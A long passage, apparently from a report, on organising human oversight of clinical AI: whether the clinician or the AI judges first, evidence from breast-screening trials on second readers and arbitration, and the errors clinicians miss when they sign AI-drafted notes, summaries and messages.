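If a physician suggests pneumonia and the model then lists it, she may take the agreement as a second, independent opinion, when the model may only have repeated hers. In the paired-error audit described earlier, if the model adopted half of the 80 errors that only the clinician made, shared errors would rise from 15 to 55 per 1,000 cases.

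The size of the effect is uncertain. All 58 sampled cases came from two vignettes, and the researchers did the analysis after noticing the pattern in the transcripts. The model listed five diagnoses, so it could include all three of the physician's without ranking any first. The trial did not measure whether repeating the physician's diagnoses made anyone less accurate, and newer models may behave differently. But hiding the physician's answer from the model is easy, and it removes the problem without relying on the model to follow an instruction.

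### Why the experiments disagree

Earlier experiments with lay participants had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which people predicted slightly better if they recorded their own prediction before seeing the AI's. They also cite a later experiment of their own, which found no difference. Several features of the experiments help explain the disagreement.

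One is how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that clinician first raises accuracy by c points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by b points when the AI is right. It improves average accuracy only if the share of wrong advice, e, satisfies

e > b / (b + c).

In Buçinca's experiment, forcing gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right, so the break-even error rate for the AI was about 21%. The AI was wrong 25% of the time, and forcing came out very slightly ahead. In Fogliato's experiment, on the findings with the most reliable reference answers, clinician first gained 4 points when the AI was wrong and lost 2 when it was right. The break-even error rate was therefore a third, but the AI was wrong on only 6% of all findings, which fits the small advantage for AI first. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so these break-even rates are only rough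 guides.

A hospital with an accurate model should therefore not expect average accuracy to rise if the clinician judges first. It might still choose that order to prevent the most harmful errors. With Fogliato's figures, though, this would be worthwhile only if the errors prevented were about eight times as harmful as the errors added. They will not always be, because a radiologist can miss a bleed by rejecting a correct flag as well as by trusting a model that missed it.

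Schlicker's result does not fit this pattern. The AI in that study was wrong on half of the recordings, which should have favoured having the clinician judge first, but participants could revise their answers and many abandoned correct ones. Fogliato's radiologists, who had a median of nine years' experience, rarely revised theirs. Recording a judgement protects it only if the clinician is willing to stand by it, and a less experienced clinician who has just read that the AI is 96% accurate may not be.

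The task also matters. The heart-sound AI output only "normal" or "abnormal", so participants had no reasoning to check and could only choose between their own answer and the AI's. The physicians in Everett's study saw arguments for and against each diagnosis. They could also earn marks by adding a good idea from the AI to their list while keeping their own best diagnosis, which is impossible in a yes/no task.

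All these experiments recorded the clinician's first answer, but just telling clinicians to "look before you check the AI" leaves no record, so a busy clinician can glance at the AI first without anyone knowing. Six of the 43 physicians in Everett's clinician-first group didn't follow the procedure, even though the researchers were paying them and collecting their transcripts. Recording an answer could also make a clinician reluctant to change it, but none of the experiments compared recorded with unrecorded first answers.

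### Setting up the order in practice

Since neither order is consistently more accurate, a hospital should choose according to what it needs the clinician to do. If she is meant to check the AI independently, she should judge first, because once she has seen the AI's result, nobody can know what she would have decided alone. For time-critical alerts, it is usually better to show the AI's result immediately and arrange an independent check afterwards.

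The two can conflict in the same tool. If a haemorrhage detector moves flagged scans to the top of the queue, a radiologist can guess what it found before opening them. Mixing flagged scans with others that are urgent for different reasons makes her guess less certain. The department can also hide the location of the suspected bleed until she has recorded an answer, so that she at least searches the whole scan.

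The radiologist's first answer can be shorter than a full report. For a head scan, it could be one click for "bleed" or "no bleed" and another for the location. If that is too much work for every scan, the department could require it on a random sample, which would still show how well its radiologists perform unaided.

To keep the model independent, the hospital should run it on the source data and save its output before the clinician's answer enters the system. A separate step can then compare the two. LLMs that read the patient's record need some care, because a referral letter or an earlier note may already contain a colleague's working diagnosis. A simple test is to run the same 30 cases with no clinician's answer, with a correct one and with a wrong one. If the model lists the wrong diagnosis much more often when the input includes it, the hospital should not treat the model's agreement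 with a clinician as a second opinion.

The software should log the first answer, the AI's output, the final answer and the time of each. Once the hospital knows the true diagnosis, it can sort the disagreements in a yes/no task into four groups:

| First answer | AI output | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician resisted an error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The AI misled the clinician |
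| Wrong | Right | Right | The AI corrected the clinician |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The clinician rejected a correction |

If the second group is large, reviewers are deferring too much. If the fourth is large, they are ignoring useful advice, as the radiologists in Fogliato's study probably did.

Bani's review of AI in cancer pathology, *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026), likewise recommends an independent first read, AI markings that the pathologist can switch off, and a record of every override. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to explain any disagreement with a confident AI about a critical finding. But if only disagreement requires an explanation, a tired radiologist could save time by agreeing. It would be fairer to ask for a short reason whenever her first answer differs from the AI's, whichever she finally chooses.

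Managers should also check whether the clinician or the AI judged first in the studies supporting a tool. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI, and the researchers told them to examine the AI's marks before the original images. Such a study can compare AI-first reading with reading without AI, but a department that plans to have its radiologists read first would need to run its own test.

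The department can also use the log to check whether clinicians are judging first. If a radiologist records "no bleed" two seconds after opening each scan and changes her answer whenever the AI has flagged a bleed, her first answer is a formality and the AI is in practice judging first.

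## Adding a second reader and settling disagreements

When a radiologist working alone disagrees with the AI, she has to settle a dispute she is part of. A hospital can avoid this by adding a second reader and a rule for settling disagreements. The best evidence on how this works comes from breast screening. European programmes generally had two radiologists read each mammogram long before AI arrived. The programmes can often find out later who was right, because a biopsy shows whether a suspicious area is cancer and cancer registries record tumours that screening did not find.

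The two most important measures are recalls and interval cancers. A recall is an invitation to come back for more tests. If those tests find no cancer, the recall was a false alarm. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening.

### Four places for the AI

In ordinary double reading, two radiologists read each mammogram. If either finds it suspicious, it usually goes to arbitration, often called a consensus meeting, which decides whether to recall the woman. There are four ways to add AI to this process.

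The AI can replace one of the two radiologists. It can also score every mammogram in advance, so that one radiologist reads the low-scoring ones and two read the rest. In a third design, the radiologist reads first, and the software alerts her only if she calls a mammogram normal and it rates the same mammogram as highly suspicious. The AI can also clear the least suspicious mammograms without a human reading them.

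| Design | Who originates | Who reviews | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces a reader | A radiologist and the model, separately | A consensus meeting, if either flags the case | The meeting, or the radiologist if neither flags it |
| AI sorts cases | A radiologist who can see the model's score | A second radiologist, for high scores only | The radiologists, or a meeting for difficult cases |
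| AI objects afterwards | A radiologist | The model, if she calls the case normal | The radiologist, or a meeting if she changes her answer |
| AI clears cases | The model | Nobody, unless the hospital checks a sample | Whoever set the threshold, in advance |

In the third design, the radiologist makes the judgement and the model reviews it, which reverses the usual roles. The model can make the radiologist look again, but it has no authority to stop anything.

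### Replacing a radiologist

The ScreenTrustCAD trial tested the first design in Sweden between April 2021 and June 2022 (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and an AI program each read the mammograms of about 55,000 women. The radiologists could not see the program's results, and any of the three readers could send a case to a consensus discussion. Because every mammogram had all three readings, the researchers could compare different pairs of readers on the same women.

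One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and led to 4% fewer recalls. The AI and one radiologist flagged more mammograms than two radiologists, but radiologists rejected enough of the extra flags in consensus discussions to prevent a rise in recalls. The researchers, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2023), estimated that for 100,000 women this design would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions. Even if each discussion took two radiologists five times as long as a reading, the extra work would equal 15,620 readings.

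A programme could instead keep both radiologists and add the AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than conventional double reading in ScreenTrustCAD. But the radiologists still do as many readings, so a programme has to decide whether it wants the AI mainly to find more cancers or to reduce their workload.

The trial is a limited guide to replacing a radiologist with software, because everyone who read a mammogram in it knew that a second radiologist would read it too. A radiologist who knows that the only other reader is software may become more careful, or may start to rely on the software.

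### Sorting mammograms by risk

The MASAI trial, also in Sweden, tested the second design by randomly assigning women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that software scored each mammogram in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total. When the software failed to analyse a mammogram, as it did for 342 women, two radiologists read it, as in standard double reading.

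Radiologists saw the risk score from the start, but they switched on the marks showing suspicious areas only after reading the images. In the previous section's terms, the score was AI first and the marks were clinician first. The researchers hoped the score would make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk mammograms and less likely to overlook cancers on high-risk ones.

The final results appeared in January 2026, in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with the earlier ones:

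| | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Standard double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this result is less certain because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the 12% reduction as established, which goes further than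 the data allow.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, the two numbers would be similar. Some of the remaining 65 would probably have been found at a later screening. Others may be due to chance or to overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the patient.

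The evidence on overdiagnosis is mixed. Screening with AI did not find more low-grade in situ cancers (early cancers that have not spread into surrounding tissue), which are the most likely to be harmless. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, and these usually grow slowly. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that were found at screening, so finding harmless cancers would also raise it.

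The number of interval cancers is also an imperfect measure of readers' mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and only 31% showed visible signs of cancer. If the same share applied to the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's standard group, perfect reading would have prevented about 29 of them, so a fall of 11, if real, would be a large improvement.

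Some cancers that need a second reader will not get one if mammograms are sorted by score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a model that also scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would read the other 55%.

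MASAI also tested the sorting and the marks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. Both groups used a form of double reading in which the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, so the second reading was not an independent review. AI might have added less to a programme in which the two radiologists read independently.

### Objecting after the radiologist has finished

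In Germany, two radiologists initially read each mammogram independently. The PRAIM study added AI to this process at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women. At least one radiologist used the AI software for 260,739 of them.

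The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms, nearly 60% of those in the AI group, as "normal" before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. Radiologists read these without help from the AI. If a radiologist called one normal, the software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted her to keep or change her answer.

| What happened in the AI group | Mammograms |
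|---|---|
| The software rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist changed her answer | 1,077 |
| The programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted about half of the alerts, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would have missed these 204 cancers without the alerts. A few might have been found anyway, because the second radiologist could also have flagged them.

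After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers were in situ, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern here than in MASAI. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

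These results depend heavily on the adjustment, because radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI software. Some used the AI viewer to read mammograms tagged "normal", then switched to their usual viewer for the harder ones, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom feature they liked. Before adjustment, the AI group had the higher recall rate, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The researchers gave most weight to cases that had similar chances of ending up in either group, and several checks supported their estimate, but a randomised trial would not have needed this correction. Some of the study's contributors work for Vara, which makes the software.

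Other programmes report similar gains. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, cites another non-randomised study in which AI use was associated with 17% more cancers detected, 32% fewer false positives and 34% less reading work. According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, several Swedish and Danish programmes already use AI, and randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. Those trials will be most useful to programmes whose radiologists, equipment or recall rates differ from Sweden's.

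### Who settles disagreements

The panel's membership varies. In the German programme, the consensus conference includes at least the two original readers and a head radiologist. In MASAI, two radiologists reassessed the case together. Australian programmes send disagreements to a third reader.

If the original readers help settle the disagreement, they can explain what they saw, but they are also judging their own findings, and the head radiologist may be the only person in the group without a position to defend. A third reader has no earlier finding to defend, but she should examine the images before learning what the others decided.

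The panel may also know which finding came from the AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists at the consensus discussion could see the AI's information. This can help if they know the AI's typical false alarms, but it can also lead them to dismiss a finding they would have taken seriously from a colleague.

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, found that among women recalled by the consensus panel, cancer was more common if the AI had flagged the mammogram than if a radiologist had. The AI's flags may simply have been better, but the panel may also have demanded stronger evidence before acting on them, in which case it probably rejected some cancers. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the trial's first results had already raised concerns that radiologists agreed too often with the software's wrong flags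 and too rarely with its correct ones.

To measure how often a panel overrules a correct finding, a programme has to follow the women who were not recalled. It can then take all the women who turned out to have cancer at a spot a reader had flagged, and calculate the share the panel had cleared. If the panel had recalled 92 of 100 such women, its overrule rate for cancers would be 8%. Separate rates for AI flags and radiologists' flags would show whether the panel treated them differently.

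Radiologists reject many AI warnings before or during arbitration. MASAI's software marked the most suspicious 1.2% of mammograms as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only about 255 of the 655 women (38.9%). Most of the other 400 probably did not have cancer, because even among the extra-high-risk women whom radiologists recalled, 28% did not have it, according to an interim analysis.

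In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know how many of the women involved had cancer and planned to find out over two to three years. About 19% of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. If the rate among rejected alerts were only a quarter of that, radiologists would have dismissed about 55 cancers that the software had flagged.

A panel could reduce bias by first looking at the marked area without knowing the source of the mark. It would record a provisional decision, then see the source and the AI's score. All marks would have to look the same. The trials did not test this approach. It would take a little longer per case, but only about 4% of the mammograms in MASAI went to a consensus meeting.

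Whether the AI's opinion stays on record can also change how people treat it. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* (2023). Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan for possible lung cancer. In three of the four sessions they saw results that supposedly came from an AI, and the researchers had made 12 of these wrong. The table shows the radiologists' errors on those 12 cases:

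| | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly cleared them | False alarms when the AI wrongly flagged the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result not kept on file, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept on file, box around the suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results led to many more errors in every condition. Radiologists made the most errors when they saw no box and believed the result would stay on file. Keeping the result on file significantly increased false alarms, while the box significantly reduced missed cancers. The experiment was small, with only four wrongly cleared cancers, and the session without AI always came first. Still, the pattern fits the same group's later finding that jurors judge a radiologist more harshly for missing something the AI had flagged.

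A hospital should keep AI results because it needs them to investigate errors and measure overrule rates. It can reduce the penalty for disagreeing with the AI by also recording the reader's first answer and the panel's reasons. When a radiologist overrules the AI, the record then contains support for her decision as well as the disagreement.

### Giving some cases to the AI alone

All three trials kept at least one human reader for every mammogram. Gommers told ecancer that the MASAI results do not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI. Others want to give AI a larger role, arguing that doctors often use AI advice badly.

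Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research made this case in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, which the Radiological Society of North America summarised in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. They argue that radiologists do not know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, so hospitals should give each a separate role. They propose three models:

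| Model | What the AI does | What the radiologist does |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first sequential | Handles the first part of the work, such as preparing the patient's history | Interprets the images |
| Doctor-first sequential | Writes the report and suggests follow-up | Begins the diagnosis |
| Case allocation | Handles some cases alone | Handles other cases alone, and shares the rest with the AI |

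A hospital could switch between models. In one of their examples, a trauma centre uses the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first model when teaching residents. They want hospitals to test the models in pilots that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes, and to publish the results.

In the two sequential models, the AI and the radiologist do different tasks, but this does not amount to separation of duties because neither necessarily checks the other. If the AI prepares a patient's history and leaves out an earlier cancer, the radiologist may interpret the scan correctly on the information she has and still reach the wrong conclusion. The hospital would need to assign someone to check the history against the record. These models also differ from the AI-first and clinician-first workflows in the previous section, where both parties answer the same question.

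Allocating cases between an AI and clinicians depends on knowing which cases each handles better. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns this from past cases for which the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis are all known. CoDoC learns at which scores the AI's answer is more reliable than the clinicians'. It then accepts the AI's answer for new cases with those scores and defers to clinicians for the rest.

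On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. Its choices did not affect any patient's care. The system learns from how one group of clinicians and one version of a model performed, so a hospital would have to retrain it if either changed, for the same reasons it would have to repeat a paired-error audit. PRAIM's software was updated ten times during the study, and three of those updates changed the AI models.

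Eisemann and colleagues used PRAIM to estimate the large-scale effects of case allocation, calculating what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal". Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected than the control group. In the actual study, radiologists recalled 1,905 women in the AI group whose mammograms had the tag and found 20 cancers among them. Automatic clearance would have spared the other 1,885 a false alarm but left those 20 cancers undetected at that screening.

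The main objection to the idea is that those 20 women may be worse off than they would have been with a human reader, even if the programme as a whole finds more cancers. Nobody can identify these women in advance or offer them a second look. A programme should at least tell women that software alone may clear their mammograms, and publish the rate of later cancers among the women the software clears.

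Human readers could probably have found more than the 20 cancers. The control group had fewer mammograms with the tag, but radiologists found 25 cancers among them, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group. The tag might have made radiologists less careful, since they spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. However, they recalled tagged women slightly more often in the AI group than in the control group, which does not fit that explanation well. The difference in detection rates is also small enough that chance, or radiologists' choice of viewer, could explain some of it.

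Human readers also use information that the software may not have. In MASAI, 169 recalls in the AI group were made because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that cleared mammograms automatically would need to send every woman with symptoms to a radiologist, whatever score the software gave her mammogram.

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* also considers who should oversee the prostate scans that its AI tool clears on its own. It cites research in which letting AI clear some scans reduced radiologists' workload by 12.5%. Having radiologists read every cleared scan would undo that reduction, so the paper suggests having them read a random sample and asking urologists and pathologists to report cancers that the AI missed.

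Cancers among cleared mammograms would be much rarer than the missed bleeds in the earlier example. Radiologists in PRAIM's AI group found one cancer for every 7,745 mammograms tagged "normal". If a programme cleared all 154,891 of them and had radiologists check 5%, it could expect to find one cancer. If the number of detectable misses doubled, it could expect to find two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Matching all cleared women against a cancer registry would give a much better estimate, but it might take two years or more.

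Radiologists might also lose practice. They learn what healthy breasts look like by reading thousands of normal mammograms, and case allocation would remove the most clearly normal ones. Without the mammograms tagged "normal", cancers in PRAIM's AI group would have made up one in 64 readings instead of one in 155. That change might keep readers alert, as MASAI's designers hoped. It might also make them too quick to suspect cancer, or leave a department unable to cope if the software failed and radiologists had to read every mammogram again. The screening trials were neither designed to measure such a loss of skill nor long enough to do so. Mixing a random sample of cleared cases into the ordinary queue would preserve some practice, and the department could use the same readings for its audit.

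### Where there is one reader and no biopsy

Most of medicine has no second reader for AI to replace. The screening trials compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, and they do not show that AI can safely replace a sole reader. A hospital where one radiologist reads each head scan would also get none of the savings seen in screening, because it would be adding a reader rather than replacing one. It would also need someone to settle disagreements between the radiologist and the AI.

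The safety net is the easiest design to transfer, because it works with a single reader. The radiologist reads the scan and records her answer, and the AI alerts her only if she called the scan normal and it rated a bleed as highly likely. The hospital would have to choose the alert threshold carefully. In PRAIM, alerts appeared on fewer than 1% of mammograms. The haemorrhage detector in earlier sections raises 99 false alarms in every 1,000 scans, so if the radiologist correctly called those scans normal, she would see a false alert on about one scan in ten. A higher threshold would produce fewer interruptions but miss fainter bleeds. The hospital might also need a separate threshold for moving urgent scans up the queue before anyone reads them.

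Arbitration is harder to transfer from mammograms to urgent cases, such as a possible bleed in the brain, because the patient cannot wait for a consensus meeting. A department can sometimes act on the more cautious answer and arbitrate afterwards, for example by keeping the patient under observation until a second radiologist has looked. Sometimes neither answer is the cautious one. A stroke patient may need a clot-dissolving drug quickly, but the drug can be fatal if the patient is bleeding. The hospital then needs a named person who can settle the disagreement within minutes, day or night.

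The lack of a later diagnosis is a bigger obstacle. If an AI warns of sepsis and the patient recovers after antibiotics, her recovery doesn't show whether the warning saved her or she never had sepsis. If the AI clears a man's prostate scan, he may not have a biopsy, and a missed cancer may take years to appear.

Hospitals in these fields can have two experienced clinicians judge a sample of cases separately, without seeing the AI's output or the original decision. The sample should include cases where the original clinician and the AI agreed, in case both were wrong. The two reviewers may make the same mistakes, so their judgment is weaker evidence than a biopsy. Where experts often disagree about the right answer, a hospital can measure whether a second reader changes decisions but may not be able to tell whether the changes are improvements.

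## Signing off AI-drafted notes, summaries and messages

When two radiologists read the same mammogram, it is obvious if they disagree, because both answer one question, whether to recall the woman. Discharge summaries are harder to compare because each may contain 40 statements about diagnoses, drugs, tests and follow-up, and two good doctors would write the same summary differently. If an LLM drafts the summary, the clinician has to check that each statement is true and that nothing important is missing.

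Hospitals and clinics use LLMs to draft three main kinds of document. Some tools summarise the patient's record, for example at discharge. Others draft replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. Ambient scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note from it. In all three cases, the clinician who signs or sends the document is usually its only reviewer.

Notes from ambient scribes are especially hard to check because the source is a conversation. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that there may be no draft to check until the consultation is over. The clinician then has to rely on memory, perhaps after seeing several similar patients. Colleagues who use the note later were not in the room, so they are even less likely to notice if the software has recorded as a decision something the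 clinician only considered.

Writing a note also helps a doctor think, because she has to organise what she has heard and commit to a plan. Most drafting tools show her the AI's version before she has done either.

### What doctors miss in discharge documents and messages

A randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department, posted as a preprint on medRxiv in October 2026, followed AI drafts through to the signed version. The figures here are provisional because they come from a summary of the trial, *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026). The researchers randomised 153 children and analysed 117 cases. Doctors prepared 59 of the discharge documents from standard templates and 58 from drafts by an LLM running on the hospital's own computers.

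Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but they corrected some kinds of error far more often than others:

| Error in the AI draft | Total | Corrected | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with no support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

A doctor who has just examined the patient may notice an invented symptom. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it replaces something that was in the notes. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and either would look normal in a medical history.

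Doctors may also have left some wrong expansions alone because they seemed harmless. Assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final physician-facing records as seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but the trial was small. If 3% of AI-assisted documents contained a serious error, a sample of 58 would include none about 17% of the time. The trial mainly tested whether families understood the documents better, and they did not.

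Doctors did worse in an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, these were a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and two failures to recognise an emergency. One patient had signs of a blood clot. The other, a child, had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses.

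PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only five noticed the problem with a reply about a child. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought they were safe to use.

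The physicians in Biro's experiment had never met the patients, whereas those in the paediatric trial had treated the children. That may help explain why the paediatric group corrected more of the errors, 24 out of 44. A doctor answering portal messages for an absent colleague is in much the same position as Biro's participants.

### Errors in notes drafted from consultations

For ambient scribes, one of the more useful studies comes from the University of California, Davis. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians there used a scribe to draft 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, on a scale from 0 to 5. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report these results:

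| Problem in the draft | Notes affected | Rated 4 or 5 for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

An accidental inclusion occurs when the scribe misuses something a person actually said. In one case, it listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Omissions were the most common problem, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious. One draft wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes.

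Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained an error rated 4 or 5. If the rate was the same across all 7,545 notes, about 400 contained such an error. The real number may be higher, because the physicians judged notes from their own consultations, usually several hours later, and could report only the errors they noticed. The pilot did not measure how many of these errors remained in the signed notes.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method in *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations, none involving a real patient, through three commercial scribes. An AI model searched the resulting 565 notes for possible errors and set aside those it rated unimportant. Two models, including the one that did the search, then tried to refute each remaining error, and a third settled their disagreements. This process confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. Human clinicians who checked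 samples of the confirmed errors agreed with 32 out of 33. Many of the errors concerned allergies and medication. Two of the scribes also described physical examinations after telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note included one, with a description of the rash.

Error rates like these depend heavily on the reviewer's standards. When Fox and colleagues gave a model the same 1,295 possible errors to review, it confirmed 9.3% with strict instructions and 79.0% with lenient ones. A hospital therefore cannot use vendors' figures to compare two scribes unless both vendors counted errors the same way.

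Clinicians' own notes also contain errors and omissions. One scribe vendor, cited by Fox and colleagues, found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. In a home healthcare study that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University described to TechTarget, about half of the patient problems discussed during visits never reached the record (*AI scribes may miss critical SDOH data*). An AI scribe could produce better notes overall and still introduce errors that the clinician would not have made.

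### Whether omissions are harder to catch

Omissions might be harder to catch than false statements because nothing on the page prompts the reader to question them. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) report that physicians who tested an AI tool for summarising patient records made 46 comments about missing information and only five about hallucinations or other errors. They conclude that omissions may be the larger threat and state that omissions are harder to detect. However, the study counted only the omissions that physicians found, so it could not test whether they are harder to detect. The tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could read only a few notes at a time, which probably caused some of the gaps.

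The evidence is much clearer for software. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested LLMs as reviewers of clinical notes. Each model scored a correct note and a copy with one error. The models gave the faulty copy the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would achieve 50%.

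The direct evidence on clinicians doesn't support the claim that omissions are uniquely hard for people to catch. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as objective errors. The experiment used four faulty drafts and 20 physicians, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

Even reviewers who are looking for omissions miss many of them. *CARE* (2026) describes a small study that asked three clinicians to compare AI summaries with the source text and highlight important sentences the summaries had left out. Without help, they found 50.4% of these sentences. A doctor reviewing a scribe's note may have no source text to check it against, only her memory.

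### Why edit counts and approval rates do not measure safety

Hospitals often track how much clinicians change AI drafts, because the software can count this automatically. A very low edit rate can be a warning that clinicians are signing drafts without reading them. Among the 207 clinicians in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), four left every section of their drafts essentially unchanged. At UC Davis, 14.9% of the notes with editing data had no edits. But some drafts need no changes, so a hospital would have to check the notes before drawing that conclusion.

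A high edit rate doesn't show that physicians are reviewing drafts carefully either. In Biro's experiment, at least 13 physicians missed the error in each draft, but no more than nine sent that draft unchanged, so at least four edited the message and left the error in it.

The amount of editing is also a poor measure of draft quality. The ear, nose and throat doctors in Taylor and colleagues' pilot changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes, yet they reported no problems in the 26 drafts they rated. Family doctors changed only 8.3% and reported some serious errors. The editing figures come from a different selection of notes than the ratings, but the contrast suggests that many edits were about style.

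Some edits make a document worse. In a South Korean study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, first manually and then by editing an LLM's drafts. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that independent raters scored the manual notes 4.03 out of 5 for completeness, the edited notes 4.23, and the unedited drafts 4.34. The physicians had removed details that the raters valued, although shorter notes can be easier to use.

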